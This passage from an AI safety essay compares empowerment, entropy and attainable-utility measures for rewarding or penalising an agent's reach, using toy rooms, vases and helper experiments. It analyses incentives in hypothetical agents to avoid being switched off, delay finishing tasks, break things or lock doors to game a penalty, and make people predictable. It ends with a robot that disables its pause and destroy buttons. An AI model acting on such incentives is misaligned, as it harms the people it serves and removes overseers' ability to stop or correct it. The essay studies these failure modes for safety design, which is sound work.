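Moreno-Bote and Ramirez-Ruiz (2023), in *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared*, had reported the same contrast in a grid world and a cart-and-pole task. The empowerment agent behaves this way because it looks for the state with the most options and tries to stay there, whereas a MOP agent earns its reward by using its options. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, treat staying put as an advantage. A simulated one-legged hopper that they trained on empowerment alone stayed standing, while one that moved at random fell over.

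The MOP agent's behaviour is the most varied, as expected, because MOP maximises variety. The empowerment agent also looked only five steps ahead in the grid and three with the cart, while the MOP agent took the whole discounted future into account.

The result for expected free energy depends on the version tested. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that their version always has a deterministic optimal policy, so the agent varies its behaviour only when several plans are equally good. Kiefer replies that a fuller version of active inference also maximises the entropy of the choice of plan. He adds that the agents in these experiments could see the whole state of the world, so the part of active inference that deals with uncertainty about the state had no effect.

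### When noise earns a reward

Most of these experiments used $\beta=0$. To test a positive $\beta$, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made one of the four rooms noisy, so that the agent jumped to a random neighbouring location whatever it did there. With $\beta=0.3$ and eight neighbours, each jump adds 0.9 bits to the reward. The agent also keeps its full reward for varied actions, up to 3.17 bits for nine equally likely ones, even though its actions have no effect in that room.

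The agent spent more time in the noisy room as $\beta$ increased. It was less attracted to the room when it looked further ahead, because an agent that can't control where it goes can't reliably reach the food. The agent therefore avoids the noise only as far as it threatens survival, and would have had no reason to leave if the room had fed it automatically.

In the cart and pole experiment, each push failed with probability $\eta$ in the right half of the track. As failures became more frequent, agents with $\beta=0$ stayed away from that half, but agents with a larger $\beta$ spent more time there, and for some settings their lives became significantly shorter. With $\beta=1$, the attraction to that half was strongest for an intermediate $\eta$. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe this as a form of stochastic resonance, a physical effect in which a moderate amount of noise works best.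 A simpler explanation may be enough, since a push is most unpredictable when it is equally likely to work or fail.

In another experiment, a pet moved at random behind a fence that the agent could open or close with a lever. The pet's location was part of the state. With $\beta=0$, the agent was rewarded for varying its own actions, including its use of the lever, and the fence was open about half the time. With $\beta=1$, the agent left the fence open almost all the time, because a free pet is harder to predict. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism, since the agent gives up some variety in its own actions to let the pet move freely. But the reward doesn't depend on what the pet wants. The agent would have the same reason to let out a fire that couldn't hurt the agent, and less reason to free a pet that moved predictably.

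### Testing Kiefer's objections

Kiefer objects that the reported experiments set $\beta$ to zero by default and so reward only the entropy of actions. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues do state this default in their methods. However, in a world without noise, $\beta$ has no effect on the best policy, because each action has only one outcome and the term that $\beta$ weights is always zero. The results from the four quiet rooms and the ordinary cart and pole would therefore be the same for any $\beta$. The objection is stronger for the mouse, because the cat moves partly at random, and a mouse with a positive $\beta$ might take more risks to keep the cat's movements unpredictable. When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues did vary $\beta$, the behaviour changed considerably.

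Kiefer is also right in his second objection that death has zero entropy only because the models leave out the decay of the body. But this omission does no harm when $\beta=0$, the setting he criticises in his first objection, because a dead agent has no actions to vary.

A positive $\beta$ can make death more rewarding than life. Suppose a robot can choose freely among nine actions at every step, which is worth 3.17 bits per step when $\alpha=1$. If it dies, the wind keeps blowing its scraps around, with 16 equally likely results at each step. That is worth $4\beta$ bits per step, which exceeds the reward for living once $\beta$ is above 0.79. The experiment with the pet used values of $\beta$ up to 1. The agents in these experiments stayed alive at such settings because the model left out everything that happens after death. A designer who wanted both a realistic model of the world and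 a reward for noise would have to exclude the agent's remains from the count.

### A bonus for reach on top of a task

Designers are more likely to add a reward for reach to an ordinary task than to use it alone. Zhao and colleagues did this with a ball that had to get to a goal on the other side of a thick wall. The box measured 20 by 20 units, the ball had a radius of 1, and it could move up to half a unit in each direction per step. Two tunnels led through the wall. The middle one was closer to the goal but narrower. The reward was

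$$R(s)=\mathbf{1}_{\text{goal}}+w\,E(s),$$

where the first term is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, $E(s)$ is the ball's empowerment over five steps, and $w$ is the weight of the bonus. Empowerment is low in the narrow tunnel because the walls block many of the ball's movements. The tunnels are also 10 units long, so a ball in the middle of one can't get out within five steps. As Zhao and colleagues increased $w$, the trained agents showed a stronger preference for the wider tunnel and took longer to reach the goal.

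They argue that the wider tunnel is safer because an agent with more possible futures can do more to prevent a bad one. This is plausible, but nothing in the experiment could harm the ball. If it hit a wall, the simulation moved it back to the surface. The experiment therefore shows that the bonus changes the route, but doesn't test whether it prevents accidents. The drones that Daubt and Redder trained could crash, so their higher success rate is better evidence that a bonus of this kind can make an agent safer.

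The bonus also gives the agent a reason not to finish, because reaching the goal ends its reach, and with it the bonus, just as the shredder does. Each episode ended when the ball reached the goal or after 200 steps, and the discount factor was 0.95. A steady bonus of $b$ per step is worth about $b/(1-0.95)$, or $20b$, while reaching the goal is worth 1. If the ball could collect more than 0.05 per step by staying in the open, it would do better to stop just short of the goal and wait for the time to run out. Zhao and colleagues don't report that this happened, but a designer who keeps raising $w$ to make an agent more careful will eventually reach that point.

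## Can a penalty on reach limit an agent's footprint?

An agent rewarded for its reach has reasons to avoid being switched off and to put off finishing its task. Penalizing reach instead might produce a cautious agent, one that does its job without gaining the means to do much else. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot whose designers might want it to keep its bucket of water out of a room with delicate electronics, even if it doesn't plan to pour any out. Carrying the water in damages nothing, so a penalty for damage wouldn't stop the robot, but a penalty on what it could do might stop it.

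### Choosing among acceptable actions

Dima and colleagues proposed disordering potential for agents that don't maximise a reward. The designer gives such an agent an *aspiration*, a range into which it must bring the expected total of some quantity. For example, the SatisfIA project describes a climate-management system that would have to keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP, rather than maximise some function of the two. Many courses of action usually meet such a target, so the designer can use safety criteria to choose among them.

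Suppose the robot in the hall has to bring out two parcels on average, and the rooms with one, two and four exits hold one, two and four parcels. It can meet this target by always taking the second door, or by taking the first door two times out of three and the third door otherwise. At each step, the agent picks a candidate action using the safety criteria. If that action would fall short of the target, the agent also picks one that would exceed it, and randomises between them so that the average meets the target. The target therefore takes priority over the safety criteria. If only the four-exit room held enough parcels, the robot would go there however high the room's score was.

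To pick candidates, Dima and colleagues suggest a *softmin* rule:

$$\pi(a)\propto\exp\Big(-\beta\sum_j\alpha_j\,g_j(a)\Big).$$

Here $g_j(a)$ is the score of action $a$ on criterion $j$, and $\alpha_j$ is the weight of that criterion. The inverse temperature $\beta$ controls how strongly the agent favours low scores. With $\beta=0$ it chooses each action with equal probability, and with a very large $\beta$ it almost always takes the action with the lowest score.

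Now suppose every room holds two parcels, so all three doors are acceptable and the robot chooses by disordering potential alone. The doors score 0, 1 and 2 bits, or 0, $\log 2$ and $\log 4$ nats. With $\beta=1$ their weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/4, so the robot chooses them with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The policy that maximises entropy has the same probabilities in the opposite order. With $\beta=3$, the probability that the robot chooses the third door falls to 1/73.

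The agent does not take the safest door every time because Dima and colleagues advise against letting any safety criterion determine the action completely. An agent that minimises a flawed score, they argue, can exploit its flaws just like an agent that maximises a flawed reward. They also see randomness as protection in itself, since a random action is "very unlikely to be special in a harmful way".

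An example from a forum post shows how minimising can go wrong. An agent has a week to come home with fourteen apples, and can pick or eat up to six a day. To discourage extreme actions, the designer scores each action by how close it leaves the target to the most or fewest apples the agent could still bring home. An agent that minimises this score picks six apples, the maximum, on each of the first two days, then picks two on the third day and rests.

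Randomness protects people only if harmful actions are rare among the candidates. If the hall had a hundred doors to four-exit rooms instead of just one, those doors would have a combined weight of 25, compared with 1.5 for the other two doors. A robot following the softmin rule would then go through one of the hundred doors 94 per cent of the time.

### Staying close to a default policy

Dima and colleagues also suggest comparing the agent with a default policy $\pi^0$, which it might learn by watching people do similar tasks. The score of an action is

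$$\log\frac{\hat p_a}{\pi^0(a\mid s)}+\text{the expected divergence in later steps}.$$

The agent has to score an action before settling on the probability of taking it, so $\hat p_a$ is a provisional estimate. With one evaluation metric, the suggested estimate is 1/3. If people take the first door half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each, the first door scores −0.58 bits for the current step and the others score 0.42 bits each. If people never take a door, its score is infinite and the softmin rule gives it zero probability.

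Measuring *maximum* entropy against a reference policy gave zero everywhere in a world without randomness, because the agent could always follow the reference. The divergence here is informative because it concerns the policy the agent will actually follow, but for the same reason it doesn't measure what the agent could do. If people nearly always go to the four-exit room because that is where the work is, this criterion favours the door to that room, even though disordering potential counts against it.

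Neither the paper nor its supplement reports an experiment on either criterion, and the notes to the SatisfIA project's software give no results. *Aspiration-based Q-learning* describes earlier experiments in which agents learned to meet targets, but these didn't concern the safety criteria. Their results were promising for multi-armed bandits (repeated choices among a few gambles) but fell short in more complex settings. None of the five posts collected in Heitzig's *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (2024) mentions a test in its title, and there seems to be no later post. For now, we have to judge the criteria by working through small cases.

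### Why a charge on changes cancels out

One natural way to penalise reach in an ordinary reward-maximising agent is to subtract reward whenever its reach grows and add reward back whenever its reach shrinks. But over a whole episode, this does not change which policy is best.

Let $r_t$ be the reward at step $t$, $V(s)$ the maximum trajectory entropy from state $s$, and $c$ the price of reach. The agent's total is

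$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big[r_t-c\big(V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)\big)\Big]=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r_t-c\big(V(s_T)-V(s_0)\big).$$

Every score between the start and the end appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these scores cancel. Terminal states score zero, so the penalties add up to $-cV(s_0)$, which is the same for every policy. In the hall, the robot's reach falls by 2.81 bits and then stays the same if it goes through the one-exit room. If it goes through the four-exit room, its reach falls by 0.81 bits and then by 2. The total drop is 2.81 bits either way, so the penalty adds the same amount to the robot's reward. Reinforcement learning researchers use rewards of this form, called *potential-based shaping*, because they can speed up learning without changing the best policy.

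The cancellation depends on how the episode ends. If a clock stops the episode in a state that still has a positive score, the agent pays for its final reach but not for reach it had along the way. The robot could spend all day at the controls of a reactor and pay nothing extra, as long as it left before closing time. Discounting also leaves a remainder. If the agent discounts its rewards by $\gamma$ per step but the charge is still the plain change in reach, the charges add up to

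$$c\Big[-V(s_0)+(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t-1}V(s_t)\Big].$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, this amounts to a penalty of one per cent of the agent's reach at each step. The softmin rule avoids the problem because it compares the scores of actions at one moment and never adds up changes over time.

One version of the penalty penalizes the *level* of reach at every step. The total penalty then grows the longer the robot stays somewhere with many possibilities, which gives it a reason to end the episode as soon as possible.

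Another way is to penalize increases in $V$ without giving credit for decreases. This fails if $V$ covers everything up to a fixed end. Without randomness, every path from the next state is the rest of some path from the present one, so the number of paths never grows and the penalty is always zero. With randomness, $V$ can rise by chance, but no action can raise it on average. For example, the lift goes at random to a room with one exit or a room with 64. $V$ is 4 bits in the lift, 0 in the first room and 6 in the second, so it rises by 2 bits half the time but falls to 3 on average. The penalty would therefore depend on which room the lift happened to reach.

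The bucket of water shows the same difficulty. A robot in the corridor could already carry the bucket into the room, so its score already includes every way of flooding the electronics. The score rises when the robot enters the room only if it covers a fixed and fairly short number of steps ahead. For example, a tunnel leads in three forced steps to state $A$, where the robot has choices again. A score that always covers the next three steps rises from 0 to 2.32 bits as the robot walks through the tunnel, and the designer can penalize that increase.

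### Comparing with what would have happened

The remaining option is to compare the agent's situation with a baseline, such as what would have happened if it had done nothing. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, worked out this approach for side effects. In their framework, the agent receives

$$r(s_t,a_t)-c\,d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1}),$$

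where $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state and $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from it. The price $c$ should be high enough to stop a robot from breaking a vase to save a few steps, but low enough to let it break eggs when its task is to make an omelette.

The choice of baseline can create bad incentives. Suppose the baseline is the agent's starting state, and a conveyor belt is carrying a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent takes the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*.

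If the baseline is instead what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent can leave the customer alone. But suppose a vase on the belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent's task is to take it off. In the baseline the vase breaks, so an intact vase is a deviation. The agent collects its reward for removing the vase and then puts it back on the belt. This is called *offsetting*.

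A *stepwise* baseline avoids both problems because it is only the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. By itself, it misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact after that step, and by the time it breaks, the baseline also has a vase on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare how the actual and baseline states would develop if the agent did nothing from then on.

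As a measure of deviation, they propose *relative reachability*, the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each state:

$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big).$$

$R(x;y)$ measures how easily the agent can get from $x$ to $y$. Without discounting, it is the highest probability of ever getting there. Because the formula averages over states, breaking a hundred vases gets a larger penalty than breaking one. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline, gives both the same maximum penalty.

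*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP), from *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), replaces states with goals. The designer chooses some auxiliary reward functions and penalises any change in how well the agent could pursue them. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a version that measures the change relative to what the agent could achieve after a baseline action $a_0$, such as doing nothing:

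$$R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,a_0)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,a_0)}.$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is the maximum total discounted reward of type $i$ that the agent could collect after taking action $a$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is meant to keep the agent able to pursue many goals, in the hope that it can still pursue the correct one after the designer fixes a mistake in the reward. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), this works in small grid worlds even when the auxiliary rewards are random and so carry no information about the correct goal.

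Both measures rank the hall's doors in the opposite order from disordering potential. Suppose the robot can also wait in the hall, where it can still reach all eleven states: the hall, three rooms and seven places outside. If it enters the one-exit room, it can reach only two of them. The table's figures don't include discounting. For AUP, they show the average change per auxiliary goal, with one goal for each place outside.

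| Door to | Disordering potential behind the door | Relative reachability penalty | AUP penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room with one exit | 0 bits | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Room with two exits | 1 bit | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Room with four exits | 2 bits | 0.55 | 0.43 |

The penalty on disordering potential is highest in the four-exit room, where the robot could do the most, while the other two penalties are lowest there because the robot gives up the least by entering. Adding both kinds of penalty to the same agent will therefore make them partly cancel out.

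Unlike relative reachability, which penalizes only losses, AUP also penalizes gains. It can therefore penalize carrying the bucket of water into the room, because $Q_i$ discounts later rewards and the agent can now achieve any goal that involves wet electronics sooner. AUP also measures changes goal by goal. Suppose a robot smashes a vase and unlocks a cabinet, losing one option and gaining another. The number of paths may stay the same, leaving its trajectory entropy unchanged, but AUP penalizes both the loss and the gain.

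Krakovna and colleagues compared all their combinations of baseline and deviation measure in grid worlds designed to reveal bad incentives. Relative reachability and attainable utility, each with the stepwise baseline, avoided interference, offsetting and indifference to the size of the damage. The researchers describe avoiding these three problems as a bare minimum, not a complete solution. The tests are still stronger evidence than any available for disordering potential, because some combinations failed them.

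### When closing things off lowers the score

A penalty on the level of reach is lowest in a dead end, so an agent can reduce it by making dead ends. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warns that an agent penalized for its empowerment might destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later. A penalty on maximum trajectory entropy creates the same kind of incentive, and we can calculate how strong it is.

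Suppose a robot has ten steps left in a room with a vase. At each step, it can break the vase or leave it alone, and nothing else varies. The vase can break at any of the ten steps or never, so there are eleven possible trajectories and the score is 3.46 bits. If the robot breaks the vase now, the score drops to zero. If it leaves the vase alone for this step, ten trajectories remain and the score is 3.32 bits, so an agent that minimises the score breaks the vase at once.

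The softmin rule gives these two actions weights of 1 and 1/10 when $\beta=1$, so the robot breaks the vase with probability 10/11. If it leaves the vase alone, it faces a similar choice at the next step. The chance that the vase survives all ten steps is about one in 40 million. If the robot tossed a fair coin at each step, the chance would be one in 1,024, so in this example the safety criterion protects the vase less than choosing at random would.

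These figures use the state recursion. Under the action-state recursion that Dima and colleagues give, both actions get the same score if the robot still has two buttons after the vase is broken, so the criterion doesn't affect which action the robot chooses.

An agent that seeks a low score also has a reason to restrict people or make them predictable, because the measure counts their free choices as disorder. In the hall with a fourth door, chance picked one of 16 outcomes behind it. Now replace chance with a person who picks one of 16 jobs for the robot. If the designer's model doesn't predict which job the person will pick, the choice counts as noise and the hall's scores stay the same, at 4.52 bits with the fourth door open and 2.81 bits with it locked. If the robot can choose whether to lock the door permanently, it does so 23 times in 30 under the softmin rule with $\beta=1$. The robot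 could also lower the hall's score to 3 bits by getting the person to ask for the same job every time.

A penalty on empowerment leaves out most of this noise, so locking the fourth door lowers the score only from 3 bits to 2.81. The softmin probability of locking falls to 8 in 15, close to even. But the incentive to break the vase is as strong as before, because the robot controls the vase completely.

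Empowerment also does not count disorder that an agent could trigger but not control. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of a button that cuts the power to a million houses, which adds only one bit of empowerment. Empowerment can also be too high, since an agent has maximum empowerment if someone writes down everything it does, even if nobody reads the notes. Trajectory entropy is higher than empowerment for the button only if the model includes the effects of the power cut. Suppose a power cut has an even chance of causing an accident in each of 20 houses. Trajectory entropy is then about 20 bits, while empowerment is still one bit. If the model records only whether the power is on, both measures give one bit.

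### Can a designer repair the penalty?

One reply is that designers should apply the criterion only weakly, as Dima and colleagues intend. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 does reduce the harm, since the robot then breaks the vase at the first step 56 per cent of the time instead of 91 per cent. But that is still more than half, and a weaker criterion also gives less protection where the score is right. A value of $\beta$ that seems mild in the hall can also amount to strict minimisation in a larger environment such as a building, where scores can differ by hundreds of bits. At $\beta=1$, a difference of only 10 bits gives odds of about 1,000 to 1.

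*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* adjusts the strength of an AUP-style penalty while the agent is running, which is better than guessing. It uses conformal methods, statistical techniques that give guarantees from a finite number of observations. The guarantee covers the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, so somebody has to be able to recognise those outcomes. Adjusting the strength also can't correct a penalty that favours the wrong actions. For example, if locking the door lowers the score, a stronger penalty will make the agent lock more doors.

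Combining several criteria is more promising, because a criterion that people's behaviour informs can oppose the bad incentives. Suppose people break the vase on one step in a thousand. If disordering potential and divergence from the default policy both have a weight of 1, and we count only the divergence of the current step, the softmin rule with $\beta=1$ becomes

$$\pi(a)\propto\pi^0(a\mid s)\,e^{-g(a)},$$

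where $g(a)$ is the disordering potential after the action. The robot now breaks the vase at the first step about 1 per cent of the time, down from 91. Over ten steps, it breaks the vase in about 5 per cent of cases, compared with 1 per cent for people. So the default policy does nearly all the protecting, and disordering potential still makes things worse. In a situation that no person has faced, there may be no default policy to rely on.

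If the criteria are ranked instead of added up, a gain on a lower one can't make up for a loss on a higher one. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks an AUP-style term for reversibility below deference to a human and below truthfulness, but above the agent's ordinary task. If a designer put reach below reversibility, the agent couldn't break a vase or permanently lock a door to lower its reach score. However, the agent would then optimise each criterion strictly in turn, which Dima and colleagues advise against. An error in a criterion near the top would override everything ranked below it.

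A reference prior can also change the incentives. If the designer gives each of the person's 16 jobs a weight of 1/16, the fourth door counts as a single exit, and locking it saves only 0.19 bits. For the vase, suppose every state with a broken vase has a weight of $w$, every other state has a weight of 1, and the score of an action includes the weight of the state that it leads to. If the robot breaks the vase now, ten states with a broken vase follow, and the total weight is $w^{10}$. If it leaves the vase alone for this step, the total is

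$$1+w+w^2+\dots+w^9.$$

With $w=1$, these are the 1 and 10 from before. With $w=2$, they are 1,024 and 1,023, which is barely enough to remove the incentive to break the vase. With $w=1000$, breaking the vase scores about 10 bits more than leaving it alone, so the robot will nearly always leave it. The repair works only because the designer has specified that broken vases matter. It therefore loses much of the appeal of a general measure, which was supposed to cover things nobody thought to list.

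The penalty could also cover only what the agent contributes. Subtracting the smallest trajectory entropy that the agent could achieve removes the entropy caused by the weather, but it doesn't help the person behind the fourth door, because the robot can decide whether to go in. The smallest entropy in the hall is zero whether the door is open or locked, so locking it still lowers the penalised entropy by 1.72 bits. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) suggests minimising only the irreversible or "destructive" part of empowerment. That would let a robot keep harmless abilities, such as moving a chair back and forth. But the ability to break a vase belongs to the destructive part, and the robot can still remove it by breaking the vase. The penalty therefore has to apply to destructive acts as well as to the ability to commit them.

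A penalty can limit the agent's footprint if it compares the agent's reach with a baseline. If the designer penalizes any difference between the robot's reach after an action and its reach after doing nothing, the penalty is 3.32 bits for breaking the vase and 1.72 bits for locking the fourth door. The penalty has to apply to losses of reach as well as gains. If losses reduced the penalty instead, the penalties would cancel again whenever doing nothing leaves the robot's reach unchanged.

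With this repair, however, the penalty no longer discourages the robot from entering places where it could do a lot. In the original hall, doing nothing leaves the robot with 2.81 bits. The penalty is 2.81 bits for going into the one-exit room and only 0.81 for the four-exit room, so the robot prefers the room that is most dangerous by disordering potential. If the designer penalizes only gains in reach, the robot has no reason to break the vase or lock the door, or to avoid doing so, and it can go through any of the hall's three doors without penalty. Penalizing gains still discourages a robot from acquiring new reach, for example by walking from an empty corridor into a control room, provided the score looks only a few steps ahead.

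A baseline also has to define "doing nothing" in a way that is safe. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* points out that a robot carrying a heavy box may do harm by suddenly stopping. It suggests replacing inaction with a policy known to be safe, even if that policy does the task badly. For the robot, that might mean putting the box down before stopping, but the designer has to work out such a policy for each kind of machine and task.

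## What happens when an agent protects the reach of others?

A robot penalized for its own reach has a reason to lock the fourth door of the hall when a person behind that door can pick any of 16 jobs. That choice adds 4 bits to the person's reach if the door is open and nothing if it is locked. A designer can therefore also reward the robot for the person's reach, which gives it a reason to leave the door open.

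*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) is an early proposal of this kind. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws require a robot to protect people, obey them and preserve itself. Salge and Polani express similar aims in terms of empowerment, so that the robot doesn't need to understand human language or conventions. Obedience, for example, becomes how much a person's actions influence the robot. The person behind the fourth door has 4 bits only if the robot does whichever job they pick. Salge and Polani illustrated the idea with proof-of-principle scenarios.

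### A copilot that doesn't know the goal

The usual way to build a helper is to have it guess what the person wants. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) compared this with rewarding the helper for the person's empowerment. A simulated person in a small grid was surrounded by heavy blocks that the helper could move. When the guessing helper had two candidate goals, one of them correct, it always succeeded, and the person needed 2.6 steps on average. When the true goal was missing from the list, the success rate fell to 55 per cent, because the helper sometimes put a block on top of the goal. The empowerment helper always succeeded, but the person needed 4.8 steps.

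Du and colleagues then tested the idea on real people in 2020, well before today's general-purpose assistants. The experiment used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land between two flags. A copilot received the lander's position and movement and the player's last 20 inputs, but not the location of the flags. It could override an input that it estimated to be much worse than the best alternative.

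One copilot learned from the game's reward alone, and the other also received a small bonus for the player's reach. Empowerment takes too long to compute during a game, so the bonus was the variance of the lander's final position over ten random continuations. Both copilots first practised for 500 games with a simulated player. Twenty people aged 21 to 49 then played 25 practice games and 50 games with each copilot, which kept learning as they played. Nobody told them how the copilots differed, and the order varied between players.

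Players landed successfully 17 per cent of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33 per cent with the one that received the bonus. They also agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the game easier (6.4 versus 5.55 on a seven-point scale). They rated it higher for control too, but that difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions. Their comments suggest that it kept the lander steadier but gave them less control over the side thrusters.

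The result supports the bonus more than it supports empowerment, because variance measures something different. Someone who can reach only the two ends of a ten-metre line gets about three times the variance of someone who can reach a hundred evenly spaced points along it. The copilot's reward also included landing at the flags. When Du and colleagues made the bonus too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, which kept the player's options open but stopped the player from using any of them.

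### Estimating another agent's choice

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted a helper that could learn from observation, without a simulator or a list of the other agent's actions. They call the other agent the leader and estimate its choice in three ways:

- *Discrete choice* is the number of states that the leader might be in after $n$ steps.
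- *Entropic choice* is the entropy of the leader's state after $n$ steps.
- *Immediate choice* is the entropy of the leader's next action.

All three measures use the leader's actual policy, not the policy that would maximize entropy. Entropic choice also covers only the final state. Franzmeyer and colleagues calculate the entropy given the helper's actions, so that the helper can't raise the score by moving at random.

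In one test, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. The helper learned to do this when it looked far enough ahead. In another, the apple lay in a dead end that the leader could reach alone. A helper with a long horizon kept out of the way, but one with a short horizon blocked the entrance to keep the leader out of a place where it would have had few options.

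In a harder game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to pick it. The leader's immediate choice was 55 per cent of its maximum with a cooperative partner and 19 per cent with a random one, so the estimate rose with success. However, the leader's policy was already fixed and competent, so the helper could not make the leader less sure of what it was doing. An entropy estimate is most likely to mislead when a helper can do that.

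### Counting goals instead of outcomes

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, start from goals. For each goal a person might have, they ask how likely the person would be to achieve it if they wanted it. A goal $g$ is a set of states, such as "being in the garden", and $V_h(s,g)$ is the probability that person $h$ reaches it from state $s$. The person's power is

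$$W_h(s)=\log_2 X_h(s),\qquad X_h(s)=\sum_g V_h(s,g)^{\zeta}.$$

$X_h$ is an effective number of achievable goals. Someone who can reliably achieve any one of $k$ goals has $\log_2 k$ bits. Heitzig and Potham call this *ICCEA power*, for "informationally and cognitively constrained effective autonomous power". They set $\zeta=2$, which favours reliability. A choice between two certain outcomes then gives 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, gives 0.

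Suppose a fully rational person takes the robot's place in the building, and each final outcome is a goal. The room with four exits gives her 2 bits by every measure. In the chance room, she reaches each of the 16 outcomes with probability 1/16 whichever goal she has, so $X_h=16\times(1/16)^2=1/16$ and her power is −4 bits. Her maximum trajectory entropy there is +4 bits and her empowerment is 0. In the hall with the chance door, her power is $\log_2(7+1/16)$, or 2.82 bits. With $\zeta=1$ it would be 3 bits, the same as her empowerment.

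Heitzig and Potham prove that for a single choice by a fully rational person, power with $\zeta=1$ is never lower than empowerment. It can be higher, as it is for the commuter, who can make sure that she arrives early but succeeds only half the time if she tries to arrive late. Her power over her arrival is $\log_2 1.5$, or 0.58 bits, compared with an empowerment of 0.32 bits.

The larger difference from empowerment is that $V_h$ depends on a model of how people behave. The robot assumes that a person acts partly from habit and partly by trying, imperfectly, to choose the best action. It also assumes that the person expects it to take the worst action it hasn't ruled out. Suppose the robot can do task A or task B, and the person has two unlabelled buttons. The person can only guess, so each goal has probability 1/2 and the person's power is −1 bit. If the robot labels the buttons and commits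 to following them, the person's power rises to as much as 1 bit. The robot therefore has a reason to explain itself and keep its promises.

### When confusion looks like freedom

Suppose a woman wants to go to the street and stands before two doors, one to the street and one to the garden. When the doors have legible signs, she picks the right one 95 per cent of the time. A helper can remove the signs, so that she has to guess, or install a mechanism that randomly sets where a door leads after she has chosen it.

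| What the helper does | Entropic choice | Empowerment | ICCEA power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the signs up | 0.29 bits | 1 bit | 0.85 bits |
| Removes the signs | 1 bit | 1 bit | −1 bit |
| Randomises where the doors lead | 1 bit | 0 bits | −1 bit |

A helper that maximises entropic choice would take either harmful action. Empowerment penalises the random mechanism, but it doesn't change when the signs are removed, since someone who knew the doors could still use them.

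Subtracting noise from entropic choice doesn't solve the problem of the signs. Franzmeyer and colleagues show that this subtraction gives effective empowerment, which depends on the leader's own policy. Without signs, the woman picks a door at random and the door determines where she ends up, so effective empowerment also rises from 0.29 bits to 1. The subtraction removes only the randomness after her choice, but her confusion makes the choice itself random. ICCEA power falls in both cases because it measures whether she would get each thing she might want.

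### Too many options, and options people want to close

The same model of imperfect choice addresses the objection that more options can make people worse off. If each of $k$ buttons fulfils a different goal, Heitzig and Potham's simplified person presses the right one with probability

$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+k-1},$$

where $\beta$ measures how rational the person is. Power is highest at about $k=(e^\beta-1)/(\zeta-1)$. With $\beta=2$ and $\zeta=2$, the best menu has six buttons, and the person picks correctly 60 per cent of the time and has 1.09 bits. With a hundred buttons, the success rate is 7 per cent and power falls to −1.05 bits. Empowerment would keep rising with every new button.

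This reply covers menus that overwhelm people, but people also close off options on purpose, for example when they sign a contract or throw away their cigarettes. If someone asked Heitzig and Potham's robot to help them do this, it would eventually comply, because otherwise the person wouldn't really have the option of giving something up. It might ask for confirmation first. In one of their examples, a person who makes errors 10 per cent of the time has to confirm twice.

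The robot is much less willing to provide the means to do something irreversible. In another example, a person who can achieve 100 goals might want a pill that causes a permanent coma. A robot with a discount factor of 0.99 provides the pill only if the chance of the person taking it at each step is below about one in a million. Most people would approve of that, but the same calculation applies to any irreversible choice that leaves a person with fewer options, including one the person has thought through carefully.

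### When the helper's model is wrong

A helper can overestimate what people can do. Du and colleagues describe a robot that operates several doors, one of them too small for the person. Opening that door doesn't give the person a new option, but a robot that didn't know the person's size would count it as one. Learning from observation, as Franzmeyer and colleagues propose, avoids some of these errors but introduces another, because a helper that has never seen a person use an exit can't tell whether the person is unable to use it or doesn't want to.

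One reply is that guessing a person's goals also depends on a model, and in Du and colleagues' grid experiment, using a wrong list of goals did more harm than ignoring goals. But the empowerment helper in that experiment had a correct model of how the person could move, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when that model is wrong.

Errors about the robot's own usefulness may be more serious. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. With its help, the person can achieve 100 goals, and at each step there is a 1 per cent chance that the person presses each enabled button. The robot usually enables only the pause button. But if it believes that the person could achieve only about one goal without it, it disables both. So an agent that protects people's reach can still resist being switched off, and is more likely to do so the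 more it overestimates how much it helps. Heitzig and Potham warn that training might produce "convenient" but inaccurate world models, and call for independent attempts to break the approach.

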